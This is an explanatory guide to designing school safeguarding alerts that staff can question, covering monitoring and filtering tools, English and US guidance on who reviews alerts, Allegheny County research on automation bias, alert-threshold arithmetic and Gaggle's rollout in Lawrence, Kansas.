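# Designing school safeguarding alerts that staff can question

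## How school safeguarding alerts work and who answers them

School safeguarding alerts are messages from software telling staff that a pupil, a piece of content or an image may show a risk, such as self-harm, abuse, violence or a weapon. "Safeguarding" is the British term for protecting children from abuse and neglect and acting on concerns about their welfare; American schools buy similar products as student safety tools. An alert is a claim about a child that someone at the school has to assess. A false alarm is an alert about something that turns out not to be a safeguarding concern. If staff act on one, police may visit a family over a piece of homework. A miss is a real concern that the tool did not flag or that staff dismissed, and it may leave a child without the help they need.

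### The main kinds of tool

*Meeting digital and technology standards in schools and colleges*, guidance from England's Department for Education, describes filtering as preventative because it blocks harmful content. It describes monitoring as reactive because monitoring reports what pupils did without stopping them.

Monitoring software runs on a school laptop or connects to pupils' email and document accounts. It compares what they type, search for and open with lists of keywords, or passes the text to a classifier, a statistical model that sorts text into categories such as bullying or self-harm. Some products also check images. A school can also work from logfiles, an internet or filtering provider's records of sites and search terms, though *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools* (2026), from the UK Safer Internet Centre, a partnership of online-safety charities, warns that these can take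 time and specialist knowledge to understand. Homework chatbots are a newer source of alerts. The Department for Education expects pupil-facing AI products to alert staff when a pupil discloses something that may be a safeguarding issue, according to its *Generative AI* product safety standards (current version January 2026).

Web filters are designed to block pages, and their alerts are a by-product. The Department for Education wants filters to alert the school after blocking content of concern, and to record the device, the time, the search term or content and, where possible, the individual. These records give staff little basis for a judgement about a child. A search for "how to make a bomb" looks the same in the log whether it came from curiosity, a chemistry lesson or a plan. Under the department's standard, teachers should report when they are teaching a topic likely to cause unusual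 activity in the filtering logs, which partly addresses this problem.

Camera-based weapon detection works on a different timescale, because the people who receive an alert may have only seconds or minutes to act. The software examines frames from security cameras for shapes that resemble a gun. When it finds one, it sends a still image to a human reviewer or straight to the school. It can detect only a weapon that is in view. A second camera angle or a call to the nearest adult will usually help the recipient more than anything in a pupil's file.

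Risk flags based on school records are triggered by a count or a score rather than by a particular event. A simple rule may raise a flag after, say, ten unexplained absences in half a term. A statistical model may instead produce a score by comparing a pupil's attendance, behaviour and past referrals with those of earlier pupils. Anyone who doubts such a flag has to ask whether the records are right and whether their usual interpretation fits this child. Ten absences may point to neglect at home, or to hospital appointments that nobody coded correctly.

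### One alert, from the keyboard to the response

In an invented case, fourteen-year-old Leah types into a document on her school laptop at 9.40 on a Tuesday evening: "I can't do this any more and nobody would miss me." Her school is in England and pays for monitoring that includes review by the vendor's staff.

The software copies the sentence with Leah's username, the time and perhaps a few surrounding lines. Leah may not have typed it, because a brother may have borrowed the laptop. The UK Safer Internet Centre recommends individual logins on shared devices so that the software can apply the right settings to each user. Individual logins also make it easier to establish who typed the sentence.

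Next the classifier scores the sentence in each of its categories. Suppose it gives 0.87 for self-harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the product raises an alert whenever that score passes 0.6. A score of 0.5 would not have alerted anyone at the school. Staff cannot dispute an alert they never receive, so the people who choose the keywords and the threshold have to raise any disagreements beforehand. The centre advises that schools should be able to add and remove keywords easily under an agreed policy, and that the system should log every change so that no one can make one alone.

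The software then attaches a severity label, here "high", which determines how quickly the alert is handled. The Department for Education's standard sets a minimum of a weekly report of incidents and an immediate report of any high-risk one, so a mistaken "low" could leave Leah's sentence waiting for the next weekly report. A person can accept the alert's category and still dispute its severity. For example, an old song lyric may belong under self-harm without needing a phone call that night.

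Now a reviewer at the vendor reads the sentence. This person can close the alert, lower the label or pass it on, and has probably seen many similar sentences, but has never met Leah. The UK Safer Internet Centre calls this "pro-active monitoring", and uses "active monitoring" for systems that send alerts to the school to deal with itself. It advises schools to find out how a provider delivers the pro-active service, including whether any of it is automated and what safeguarding capability the provider's team has. Without that information, a school could easily assume that a person had reviewed an alert when only a second piece of software had. If the vendor's reviewer wrongly closes an alert, the school may never learn that it existed, and nobody who knows the child can object.

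In Leah's case, the vendor's reviewer phones the school's designated safeguarding lead (DSL), the senior member of staff responsible for safeguarding and child protection. The DSL opens the whole document, which the reviewer could not see. It is a diary entry in the voice of Eva Smith, the young woman who takes her own life in J. B. Priestley's play *An Inspector Calls*. Leah's English class is studying the play, so the alert now looks like a false alarm.

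The DSL still has to choose a response. She could close the alert with a note, speak to Leah in the morning, telephone home or ask the police to visit. She looks at Leah's record, finds no reason to avoid contacting the family, and rings Leah's mother to make sure that Leah is safe tonight. She leaves the question of what the sentence meant until the next day. Others can still disagree with her. A deputy may think the call was too much or too little, and Leah can explain what she was writing. If the alert proves mistaken, the school can tell the vendor. The centre advises schools to understand how to report both false alarms and concerns the tool failed to flag.

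### Who answers alerts in England

The Department for Education's *KCSIE 2026* (2026) is the current edition of *Keeping children safe in education*, the statutory guidance that schools and colleges in England must have regard to. It came into force on 1 September 2026. Its online safety chapter makes governing bodies responsible for ensuring that the school has appropriate filtering and monitoring. A named member of the senior leadership team is to review these systems each year, with support from the designated safeguarding lead (DSL) and IT staff. Leaders and relevant staff should understand the systems, manage them effectively and know how to escalate a concern to someone with more authority or to an outside body such as children's services or the police. The chapter does not mention human review of individual alerts.

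The Department for Education's filtering and monitoring standard divides the daily work among senior leaders, the designated safeguarding lead (DSL) and IT support. Senior leaders buy the systems, document what the school blocks or allows and why, oversee reports, and make sure that staff act on reports and concerns. The DSL checks relevant reports, responds to safeguarding concerns that the systems identify, and assures governors that the systems work. IT support, which may be an outside contractor, maintains the software, produces the reports and carries out technical actions after a concern. Where IT staff manage device monitoring, the department wants them to have safeguarding training and to record and report concerns to the DSL. A technician may well therefore be the first person in the school to see an alert. The standard gives that technician a duty to pass concerns on but no stated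 authority to dismiss them.

The Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education 2026 Government consultation response* (2026) reports that respondents worried about the burden of reviews and about who was supposed to do what. The department answered that governors should make sure checks happen but need not do them personally. *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026), from SWGfL, an online-safety charity that also sells safeguarding tools, adds that the job description of the designated safeguarding lead (DSL) must now include understanding filtering and monitoring, and that staff training must cover how to escalate concerns.

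The Department for Education also added wording on cover for an absent designated safeguarding lead (DSL), which affects how a school handles an alert at 9.40 in the evening. It defines robust cover as a clear, reliable and known arrangement through which staff can raise, manage and escalate concerns without delay whenever the DSL is unavailable. Some respondents asked whether this applied outside normal school hours. The department replied that schools can decide how the arrangements operate, provided that somebody appropriately covers the responsibilities. Smaller schools had said that they would struggle to provide adequate cover. In such a school, an evening alert may wait or go to a head teacher with much less practice at judging alerts.

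The UK Safer Internet Centre goes furthest on human review. It describes active monitoring as most effective where a school has the capability and capacity to interpret the volume of alerts and assigns people with safeguarding expertise to review, prioritise and act on them. The centre's summary of the changes, *Appropriate Filtering and Monitoring* (2026), repeats that monitoring needs sufficient staff, the right expertise and processes for reviewing alerts. The centre's guidance is advisory, although the statutory guidance refers schools to it. The centre presents human review as a condition of the system working well, but does not require a person to judge every alert before anyone acts.

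None of these documents explains how a designated safeguarding lead should dispute an alert. The Department for Education's standards for AI products are quite detailed about delivery. The product must obtain the lead's contact details during set-up, confirm them before activation and send high-risk alerts within an agreed timescale. The monitoring section of the standards does not require a way to report back that an alert was wrong. The closest requirement, in the governance section, is a formal complaints mechanism for safety issues with the software. The filtering and monitoring standard is a little more useful, since it calls for a documented process for recording incidents, the action taken and the outcome. A school that keeps these records properly will at least know which alerts came to nothing.

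A further question is whether a school can leave the judgement to outside reviewers. The Department for Education says it has amended the 2026 guidance to reinforce the principle that a school cannot transfer safeguarding responsibility, even where a third party employs the individuals concerned. The department was writing about people such as contractors and visiting staff, and may not have had a vendor's remote reviewer in mind. Still, it would be strange to read the principle as letting that reviewer make the final decision about Leah.

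The department's filtering and monitoring standard and the centre's monitoring guidance cover online activity. Neither deals with weapon-detecting cameras or with risk scores from attendance and behaviour records, so a school that buys one of those has to work out the roles for itself.

### Who answers alerts in the United States

The United States has no national role like the DSL. School districts decide who receives alerts, usually a principal or assistant principal, a counsellor, psychologist or social worker, and, for threats and weapons, a school resource officer (a police officer stationed at the school). Some states, including Virginia and Florida, require threat assessment teams that bring several of these people together. At night, a district may rely on the vendor to phone an administrator at home and, if nobody answers an urgent alert, to call the police.

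The recipient's job probably influences the first response to an alert. A counsellor will tend to start by talking to the pupil, and a police officer by making sure that nobody is in immediate danger. Both are reasonable, but a conversation with a counsellor gives more chance to discover a misunderstanding before anything drastic happens. Choosing who is on the contact list is therefore part of designing the alert, even though it may look like an administrative detail when the district fills in the form.

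### Terms for trusting and doubting an alert

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount evidence against it. Suppose a head of year has just seen a boy put a long black umbrella in his locker, and a camera system then reports a rifle in the same corridor, with a picture of the same boy. If the head of year trusts the report over what he saw and orders a lockdown, he makes a *commission error*, which means acting on an automated warning that is wrong.

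An *omission error* occurs when staff overlook a problem because the tool gave no warning. For example, a form tutor notices that a girl has started wearing long sleeves in hot weather and flinches when someone touches her arm. He checks the monitoring dashboard, finds nothing under her name and does nothing further. But the dashboard covers only what she types on a school device, and she may never have typed anything there about the problem.

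*Alert fatigue* is declining attention to alerts after many of them have proved unimportant. A deputy DSL who has opened forty alerts about biology homework skims the forty-first, in which an adult asks a pupil to keep their conversations secret. If anything, she trusts the software too little, so a remedy for automation bias, which is excessive trust in software, may not help her.

An *override* is a recorded staff decision that differs from the tool's recommendation. For example, a DSL might change "high" to "no concern" and note that the text came from a play studied in class, or raise a "low" to "high". The Department for Education uses the word differently when it says that nobody in a school, including system administrators, may override the blocklists of illegal websites. That rule applies to web filtering and does not limit what a DSL may conclude about an alert.

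*Appropriate reliance* means following the tool when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. For example, a DSL relies on it appropriately if she acts on an alert about a pupil searching for ways to hide bruises and closes one about a history essay on the Holocaust. Appropriate reliance has to be judged over a series of alerts, because anyone can be right once by luck, and someone who dismisses every alert will be right about all the false alarms.

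### Questioning an alert can raise concern

Staff question an alert by checking it against what else is known about the child. *Keeping children safe in education* has long stated that no single practitioner can have a full picture of a child's needs and circumstances, and the software's picture is narrower than any practitioner's. The UK Safer Internet Centre suggests that schools consider whether monitoring can connect to their safeguarding and wellbeing records, so that staff can better understand the context of what a pupil did online. Much of the relevant knowledge is unrecorded, though, so someone has to ask for it.

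On Wednesday morning Leah's DSL speaks to the English teacher, who confirms that the class had to write a diary entry, but as Sheila Birling, who is alive at the end of the play. Leah had chosen Eva Smith herself. Her form tutor mentions that Leah has been eating lunch alone since half-term. Neither fact proves anything, and the sentence may still be only fiction. But the DSL now has better grounds for concern than the alert gave her, because she doubted it and kept checking. If she had seen questioning as a way to clear alerts, she would have stopped when she found the name Eva Smith, which took her about a minute.

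## What is known about deference to automated warnings in safeguarding work

Before designing alerts, it helps to know whether safeguarding staff tend to accept whatever the software reports or to have alert fatigue. Staff who accept every report need to slow down and see more evidence, but extra steps will mostly annoy staff with alert fatigue, who need fewer and more accurate alerts.

Unusually detailed evidence comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff have worked with a computer-generated risk score since 2016. The county has let researchers compare the scores with thousands of real decisions, including those made during a long period when many of the scores were wrong. This evidence applies to schools only indirectly, because a hotline worker decides whether the county should investigate a family after someone has phoned about a child, whereas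 a designated safeguarding lead (DSL) decides how to respond to a software alert.

### A score with a default decision attached

Pennsylvania law requires Allegheny County to investigate certain reports, such as those alleging sexual abuse. For many others, staff decide whether to send the report for investigation ("screen it in") or take no further action ("screen it out"). The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a score to consider when they decide.

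In an April 2024 research summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains that developers built the tool from nearly 77,000 earlier referrals and 800 items of administrative data, such as previous reports to child welfare. The first version contained two statistical models. One estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. The software converted each estimate to a whole-number score from 1 to 20 and showed staff only the family's highest score. If one child scored 1 and 15 on the two models and a sibling scored 10 and 3, staff saw only the 15. Later versions predict only removal from home, because a high re-referral score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

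*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes what staff saw in the early years. The screen placed the score in a low (1 to 9), medium (10 to 14) or high (15 to 20) band. When any child's foster-care score reached 18, the screen labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the label, a supervisor could still screen the family out after documenting the reasons. Staff saw the label often, since it applied to 29.3% of the children in discretionary referrals.

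The county has since added defaults for high and low scores. As of April 2024, a score of 18 to 20 with at least one child under 16 in the household triggers a "high-risk protocol", and the software preselects an investigation. A score of 1 to 12 where every child is at least seven triggers a "low-risk protocol", and the software preselects no investigation. In both cases the screen shows the name of the protocol instead of the score. Supervisors can change either default and, according to the county, regularly do.

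Two details of the procedure affect how far the research can be trusted and applied. First, the investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so whether the visit leads to services is a fairly independent check on the decision to investigate. Second, published accounts disagree about when the worker sees the score. Cheng and colleagues describe the worker gathering the facts, making a recommendation and only then running the tool. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), a separate team, describe the worker entering the facts, receiving the score and then making a recommendation. If the first account is right, the worker forms a view before seeing the score, which may explain some of the independence that researchers observed. In both accounts, the supervisor, who makes the final decision, reads the file with the score already in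 it.

### When the score was wrong

To measure automation bias, researchers need cases where the automated advice was wrong and the person had some way to tell. It would be unethical to send false scores to a working child-abuse hotline on purpose, but in Allegheny a software fault produced them. The tool drew on live databases, and for some items the query wrongly returned zero. A family with a history of contact with services could be scored as if it had none. The county later found and disclosed the fault, and could then recalculate the scores staff should have seen.

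De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, treated this accident as a natural experiment because it created roughly the comparison an experimenter would have wanted. They examined decisions from August 2016, when the tool came into use, to December 2017, excluded referrals over which staff had no discretion, and compared the displayed score with the corrected one. The two scores were usually equal or close. Where they differed, the displayed score was more often too low.

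If staff had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated the same share of families with scores between 11 and 15 whether the score was right, too high or too low. Instead, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. Later outcomes supported their suspicions fairly well. Among the families they investigated, more than half of those with an underestimated score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the rest. Even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low, staff were as likely to investigate as when the mandatory label was showing.

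The result was weaker for scores that were too high. Staff investigated 66% of the cases that carried the mandatory label and 57% of the cases where the label appeared only because of the fault. The difference is in the right direction, but it is hard to say whether 57% was too high, because a family whose corrected score was 17 might well have needed a visit anyway. Lower down the scale, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff recognised an inflated score.

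Staff still took the tool into account. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%. The overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%, probably because the county investigates as many families as it has staff for, so the tool changed which families received a visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff avoided both automation bias and its opposite, *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to disregard a tool's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

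The study's main weakness is that the fault was not random. It turned real entries into zeros, so it could only lower the count for a family that had something on file. Those families may have been in more danger than others with the same corrected score, for reasons obvious to anyone reading the record. If so, staff would have investigated them more often even without noticing that the score was wrong. The study therefore gives good evidence that staff did not follow the number blindly, but weaker evidence that they could detect errors in it.

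De-Arteaga and colleagues also think the working arrangements helped. Staff could hear the caller's account and open the same records from which the software drew its false zeros, and many had learned to make these decisions before there was a score. A DSL often has similar access to information, since she can open a pupil's file or speak to a form tutor. But if the vendor sends her a single sentence without access to the document it came from, she is in a worse position than the Allegheny staff, and their results are a poor guide to how well she will do.

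According to Cheng and Chouldechova, staff did not know about the fault, and the county did not repair it until February 2019, two and a half years after the tool went live. (Cheng and colleagues treat the scores as correct from the end of 2017.) Staff disagreed with individual wrong scores many times without discovering that the scores shared a defect. The same could easily happen in a school, where ten staff might each close a mistaken alert about the same set text and never learn that the others had done so.

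### Wrong flags and the supervisor's approval

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later reworked their analysis in a longer version with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, and reached a more qualified view. They used regression to estimate the effect of one factor while holding constant the month, the individual worker and the type of allegation. They also compared cases by their corrected scores to see whether staff treated a family differently because the displayed score was wrong.

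The reassuring result held for families whose displayed scores were too low. Staff were more likely to investigate these families than families with the same corrected score and an accurate display, and the investigations more often led to services or a reopened case. The omission errors that most worry safeguarding staff, where a low rating leads everyone to overlook a child, do not seem to have been common.

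When the mandatory label appeared by mistake, the estimated odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times those for similar cases without the error. The investigations that followed also seemed less likely to lead to anything. This is the pattern one would expect from commission errors, and Fogliato and colleagues describe it as a "slight" tendency towards automation bias. The estimated effect is large, but the evidence for it is slight, resting on only 41 wrongly labelled cases. If the label had made no difference, chance alone would produce a result this strong about twice in a hundred tries, which misses the threshold of less than once in a hundred that the researchers had set in advance.

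The two versions reach different findings because they make different comparisons. The 2020 paper compares wrongly labelled cases with correctly labelled ones and finds fewer investigations, which suggests that staff resist wrong labels. The later version compares wrongly labelled cases with similar unlabelled cases and finds more investigations, which suggests that staff give in to wrong labels. Both can be true. Suppose staff would investigate 50% of a certain group of families without a label, and 70% of families correctly labelled as high risk. If a mistaken label raised the first figure to 60%, staff would have partly resisted the label and partly yielded to it.

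Something similar seems to have happened with inflated scores in general. Fogliato and colleagues compared cases with the same corrected score and found slightly more investigations when the displayed score was too high. Cheng and Chouldechova found slightly fewer investigations for inflated scores than for accurate ones when the displayed score was the same. Staff may therefore have partly followed the displayed score. The evidence for this is not strong, because investigators found that families with inflated scores were no less likely to need services, and staff may have had good reasons for the extra visits.

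Even a much larger sample would not show why a mistaken label led to more investigations. A worker might see "mandatory" and conclude that the family must be dangerous, which would be automation bias in the strict sense. Or she might think the label is wrong but decide the case isn't worth taking to her supervisor, in which case her judgement is sound but the procedure has discouraged her from using it. Showing better evidence would address the first problem and making the override easier would address the second, so a designer who doesn't know the cause could easily spend a lot of effort on the wrong fix.

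Cheng and Chouldechova found that, across the whole range of scores, cases with higher scores were more likely to be investigated. Among cases above the mandatory threshold, the score made no detectable difference after they adjusted for other features of the referral. The range above the threshold is narrow, which left little room for a difference to appear, but it is also possible that staff stopped weighing the score once they saw the mandatory label. School products that label an alert "high" severity could have the same effect, though evidence from a hotline in Pennsylvania is not enough to assume so.

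Staff rejected the label fairly often. Cheng and colleagues report that supervisors screened out 21.0% of the children who carried it. De-Arteaga and colleagues put the share investigated at 66%, which implies that staff screened out about a third, and an earlier study that the county cites puts overrides at about a quarter. The teams selected their cases differently and did not all count the same unit, so the figures need not agree. By any of these figures, requiring approval did not stop staff from disagreeing with the label. If a school makes its DSL get the head teacher's agreement before closing a "high" alert, some wrong alerts will probably stay open that would otherwise have been closed, but the school has no basis for predicting how many.

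### Experienced and newer staff

Many of the Allegheny staff had done the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would be as independent. To investigate, Cheng and Chouldechova divided 76 hotline workers into three groups: 11 senior workers who had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool was introduced and at least 300 after, 16 junior workers who had started after its introduction, and 49 temporary workers. The data covered 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to the end of 2019.

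Junior workers followed the score a little more closely than senior workers. After adjustment for the details of the referral, each extra point on the score was associated with a rise in the chance of an investigation of about 1.1 percentage points for junior workers and 0.8 for senior workers. Over the full range from 1 to 20, that difference adds up to roughly six percentage points. Senior workers also investigated more families at every score. Temporary workers followed the score about as loosely as senior workers did.

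However, experience made no detectable difference when the displayed score was wrong. All three groups were more likely to investigate when the score was too low, by about 14 or 15 percentage points in cases without the mandatory label, but none adjusted reliably when it was too high. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that inflated scores may be harder to spot, or that staff may prefer an unnecessary investigation to a missed child. School staff will recognise the second explanation, because wrongly closing an alert is harder for a DSL to live with than making an unnecessary phone call, which usually calls for an apology.

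This design can show that groups of workers behave differently, but not which group is right. Cheng and Chouldechova acknowledge this limit, which arises because they had no dependable record of which children had suffered harm. The design also can't fully separate the effects of differences between workers from those of differences between their cases. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff. The average scores of the three groups were almost the same, but a case can be complex without scoring high.

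Allegheny is also only a loose comparison for schools. Its junior workers had seen a score beside almost every case they had handled there. A newly appointed DSL will have dealt with plenty of concerns that no software raised, because teachers and pupils bring them to her. She may therefore stay practised in using her own judgement, even if the monitoring software was running long before she arrived. A member of the vendor's review team who reads only alerts all day is more like Allegheny's junior workers than the DSL is.

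### What staff added to the tool, and what the tool added to staff

Whether staff should defer depends partly on what happens when they don't. Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions staff made between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical rule in which the tool alone decided, sending every child with a score of 15 or more for investigation and no others. They used corrected scores throughout.

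The rule would have sent 71% of Black children and 51% of white children for investigation, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff working with the tool investigated 61.8% of Black children and 52.8% of white children, a gap of 9 points. Before the tool, the gap was 11.3 points. The published percentages imply that staff departed from the rule for more than a third of the children in each group. Not all of these departures were overrides, because the researchers invented the rule and a score of 14 did not instruct anyone to close a case. But if staff had been deferring heavily to the tool, their decisions would have matched it much more closely.

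Interviews and observation in July 2021 with nine caseworkers and four supervisors helped explain the disagreements. The staff thought the tool overrated families with long records of public services and gave too little weight to the allegation itself. In one case the researchers watched, a family scored 20 after a judge asked the county to look into it. The caseworker wanted to screen the case out because the child was already in custody and an investigation would serve no purpose. In another, the tool scored a family at 11, and the worker recommended an investigation because of a combination of alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and untreated dental problems. The worker said that any one or two of these would not have been enough.

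But staff did worse than the imaginary rule on another measure in the same comparison. The rule was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. A decision counted as right, roughly, if a child sent for investigation later went into foster care or was reported again, or if a child not sent had neither outcome. A school that judged its DSL this way would conclude that she should override the software less.

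The measure favours the tool because it uses the outcomes that the developers trained the tool to predict. It is also partly circular, since an investigation can lead to a foster-care placement. The staff wanted to know whether the child was safe now, such as whether there was food in the house or whether a parent was using drugs. Several regarded a second report as a poor sign of danger because some parents report each other out of spite. It remains unknown whether staff or the tool would be better at judging immediate safety.

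As evidence that staff needed help, the county reports that before it introduced the tool, hotline workers investigated nearly half of the referrals at the bottom of the risk scale and took no further action on a quarter of those at the top. The tool itself supplied those risk ratings, so the figures are weaker evidence than they seem, but they are a reminder that unaided judgement can also fail children.

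The county summarises a later study, published in 2023 by Rittenhouse and colleagues, that compared Black and white children before and after the tool's introduction and used referrals the tool did not affect as a check on other trends. Among the highest-risk referrals, they estimated that the gap in investigation rates fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that the tool alone would have widened the gap, because Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with staff who did not, while Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with the tool alone. Staff and software together may have done better on this measure than either would have done separately. Cheng and colleagues are cautious about crediting the tool with any of the improvement, since other policies changed at around the same time. The county's summary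 is also not neutral, because the county runs the tool and has an interest in its reputation.

A randomised trial deals with the problem of other changes, because they should affect both groups alike. Grimon and Mills (2022) ran one in Larimer County, Colorado, on a similar tool for screening calls. According to the county's summary, the tool reduced the gap between Black and white children by 50% for investigations and by 56% for hospital admissions due to injury. The second figure is valuable because it concerns harm to children and does not depend on an official's decision. A randomised trial is the best of the designs described here for causal claims about introducing a tool.

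The trial is less useful for understanding deference. It estimates the average effect of giving staff the tool, which could be good even if they follow it blindly, provided that it is usually right. Learning what staff do when the tool is wrong would require identifying the wrong scores and looking at those decisions separately. The county's summary does include one relevant observation. In Colorado, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2023) saw staff rely less on the algorithm when they had better information from other sources. If that holds more widely, a DSL's deference will vary from one alert to the next, and she will be most likely to defer at night, when the school office is closed and she has nobody to ask.

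### How far this carries over to a school

None of these studies measured automation bias among school staff, so their figures cannot be used as the share of false alarms that a DSL would act on. There are also reasons to expect different results in schools.

One is the kind of judgement involved. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out in their review of earlier research that most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, where a person could in principle establish the facts, such as whether a patient has a disease or a cockpit instrument is faulty. Most studies of algorithm aversion concern predictions about what people will do. Allegheny's score is a prediction, and so is a school's risk flag based on attendance and behaviour records. A camera alert is much closer to a diagnosis, since the object in the boy's hand either is a gun or isn't. Keyboard alerts fall in between, because the DSL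 has to establish what the pupil wrote and meant and then judge what might happen next. On this reasoning, the relative independence of the Allegheny staff is most relevant to record-based flags and least relevant to cameras. The same review links over-reliance to time pressure, which is another reason not to be reassured by the Allegheny findings when choosing a weapon-detection system.

Allegheny hotline staff picked up many cases that had been scored too low. This is the most encouraging finding from Allegheny, but it may also transfer worst to schools, because staff could do this only when a phone call had put the case in front of them, whatever its score. A DSL never sees a message that scores below the alert threshold, so that kind of omission error is caught only if a teacher or friend notices something. The hotline evidence applies a little better to alerts that arrive with a mistaken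 "low" label, if she has time to read them. The Allegheny evidence is thinnest on false alarms, which are the errors that an alerting system puts in front of her, and that evidence includes the 41 wrongly labelled cases.

Every Allegheny referral passed through at least two people. Cheng and colleagues also watched staff consult one another across the cubicles, and supervisors discussed the cases they were unsure about. The studies attribute departures from wrong scores to "workers", but a colleague who overheard the call and remembered the family may have contributed to some of them. A DSL in a small school may have a deputy who teaches all day, or no deputy. The data do not show how well an Allegheny worker would have done alone.

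Researchers could measure deference in schools directly if they had a set of alerts for which someone had independently established the right answer, and a record of what staff decided before they learned it. Ordinary school records rarely provide this. The incident logs that the Department for Education asks for will show that a DSL closed an alert, but unless something happens later, nobody is likely to find out whether she was right. Interviews can reveal why staff trust or distrust a product, but they are a poor way to count commission errors, because staff cannot report accepting a wrong alert if they never noticed it was wrong.

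Designers do not yet have good reason to assume either that a DSL will obey the software or that she will catch its mistakes. The Allegheny staff departed from faulty scores under particular conditions, one of which was the time they had for each call. Cheng and Chouldechova report that a hotline worker spent 25 to 35 minutes on the average call, from gathering information to completing the report for the supervisor. At 25 minutes each, twenty alerts would take a DSL more than eight hours.

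## Setting thresholds so that staff have time to review alerts

If a designated safeguarding lead (DSL) has two hours for twenty alerts, she can spend six minutes on each. That is long enough to read the flagged sentence and open the document it came from, but not to do as Leah's DSL did, and find the English teacher and ask the form tutor how the pupil has been. Without time for such conversations, a DSL can close an alert because it looks like homework, or act on it because it is labelled "high", and either way she hasn't questioned it. A clearer screen or a better procedure for disputes will help little until the number of alerts is manageable.

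### Why most alerts can be false when the tool is fairly accurate

The *base rate* is the share of pupils who have a real concern in a given period. *Sensitivity* is the share of those pupils whom the tool flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of all other pupils whom it flags. These three rates together determine the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged pupils who have a real concern.

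In an invented school of 2,000 pupils, 20 have a real concern in a particular month, a base rate of 1%. The tool flags 18 of the 20 (90%) and misses 2. It also wrongly flags 99 of the other 1,980 pupils (5%). The DSL therefore receives 117 alerts, of which about 15% are real (the positive predictive value). At 15 minutes each, the alerts take her about 29 hours to review, including almost 25 hours on false alarms.

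A vendor could truthfully say that this tool finds nine in ten children with a real concern and wrongly flags only one in twenty of the rest, even though 85% of the alerts the DSL receives are wrong. Pupils without a concern outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces a lot of false alerts. A buyer who hears "5% false positives" should ask whether the vendor means 5% of pupils without a concern or 5% of alerts.

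The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

The positive predictive value here is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15.4%. Perfect sensitivity would raise it only to about 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to about 48% and reduce the review time to 9.5 hours. The value also depends on the base rate. If only 5 of the 2,000 pupils had a real concern, it would be about 4% for the original tool, so a figure from one district may not hold in another.

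Schools can lower the false-alarm rate by raising the score at which the product sends an alert, but they will usually miss more real concerns too, because some of those score low. Leah's sentence scored 0.87, so the school would never have seen it with a threshold of 0.9. The last row below shows what would happen if the stricter setting reduced sensitivity to 70%.

| Setting | True alerts | False alarms | Misses by the tool | Positive predictive value | Review time |
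|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 5% false-alarm rate | 18 | 99 | 2 | 15% | 29 hours |
| 90% sensitivity, 1% false-alarm rate | 18 | 20 | 2 | 48% | 9.5 hours |
| 70% sensitivity, 1% false-alarm rate | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% | 8.5 hours |

The software misses four more children at the stricter setting in the last row than at the looser setting in the first. Whether the school also misses more children depends on what the DSL would have done with the extra alerts. Suppose she has ten hours a month, enough to review 40 alerts properly. At the looser setting, if she reviews alerts in order of arrival, she will reach about 6 of the 18 real concerns flagged. At the stricter setting, she can review all 34 alerts and reach all 14 real concerns flagged.

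If she could pick out the worrying alerts at a glance, the looser setting might well be better. The stricter setting also leaves no record of the children it misses, whereas an unread alert stays on file. Published research does not help in estimating how many children a tool misses. In an essay for Time, researchers from RAND, an American research organisation, wrote that no studies had looked at how often these programs fail to flag pupils at risk of suicide.

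### What happened in Lawrence, Kansas

Vendors keep their false-alert rates private, according to the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). The public can therefore learn these rates only where a school has kept its own count. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, kept one. It introduced Gaggle, which scans pupils' school email and documents, on 20 November 2023.

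The Lawrence Journal-World reported in *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district* that Gaggle made 408 detections in roughly its first four weeks, of which 188 became alerts. Gaggle sorted detections into three tiers. It recorded minor violations such as swearing without sending an alert, sent a non-urgent alert for "Questionable Content", and phoned, texted and emailed administrators about the most serious cases. About 95% of the alerts were non-urgent and nine were urgent. Many staff had expected the software to alert them only rarely, and the superintendent apologised to administrators and mental health staff for the messages they had received outside working hours.

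At 15 minutes each, 188 alerts would take 47 hours, which a whole district could probably absorb over four weeks, but a calculation based only on reading time misses the larger problems in Lawrence. Alerts arrived at all hours, and some went to mental health staff who had received no training and did not know what the messages were. Kansas law also requires parental consent before a school carries out a mental health evaluation, so these staff could do little about a possible suicidal thought until they had spoken to a parent.

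The district defended Gaggle by comparing it with the old content filter, which was still running and had produced 546,572 keyword detections over the same weeks, most of them false. Gaggle did far better by that comparison, but staff can't have been reading the filter's detections, which would have taken more than 9,000 hours at one minute each. In practice, people on the contact list went from having a log they could ignore to getting messages on their phones.

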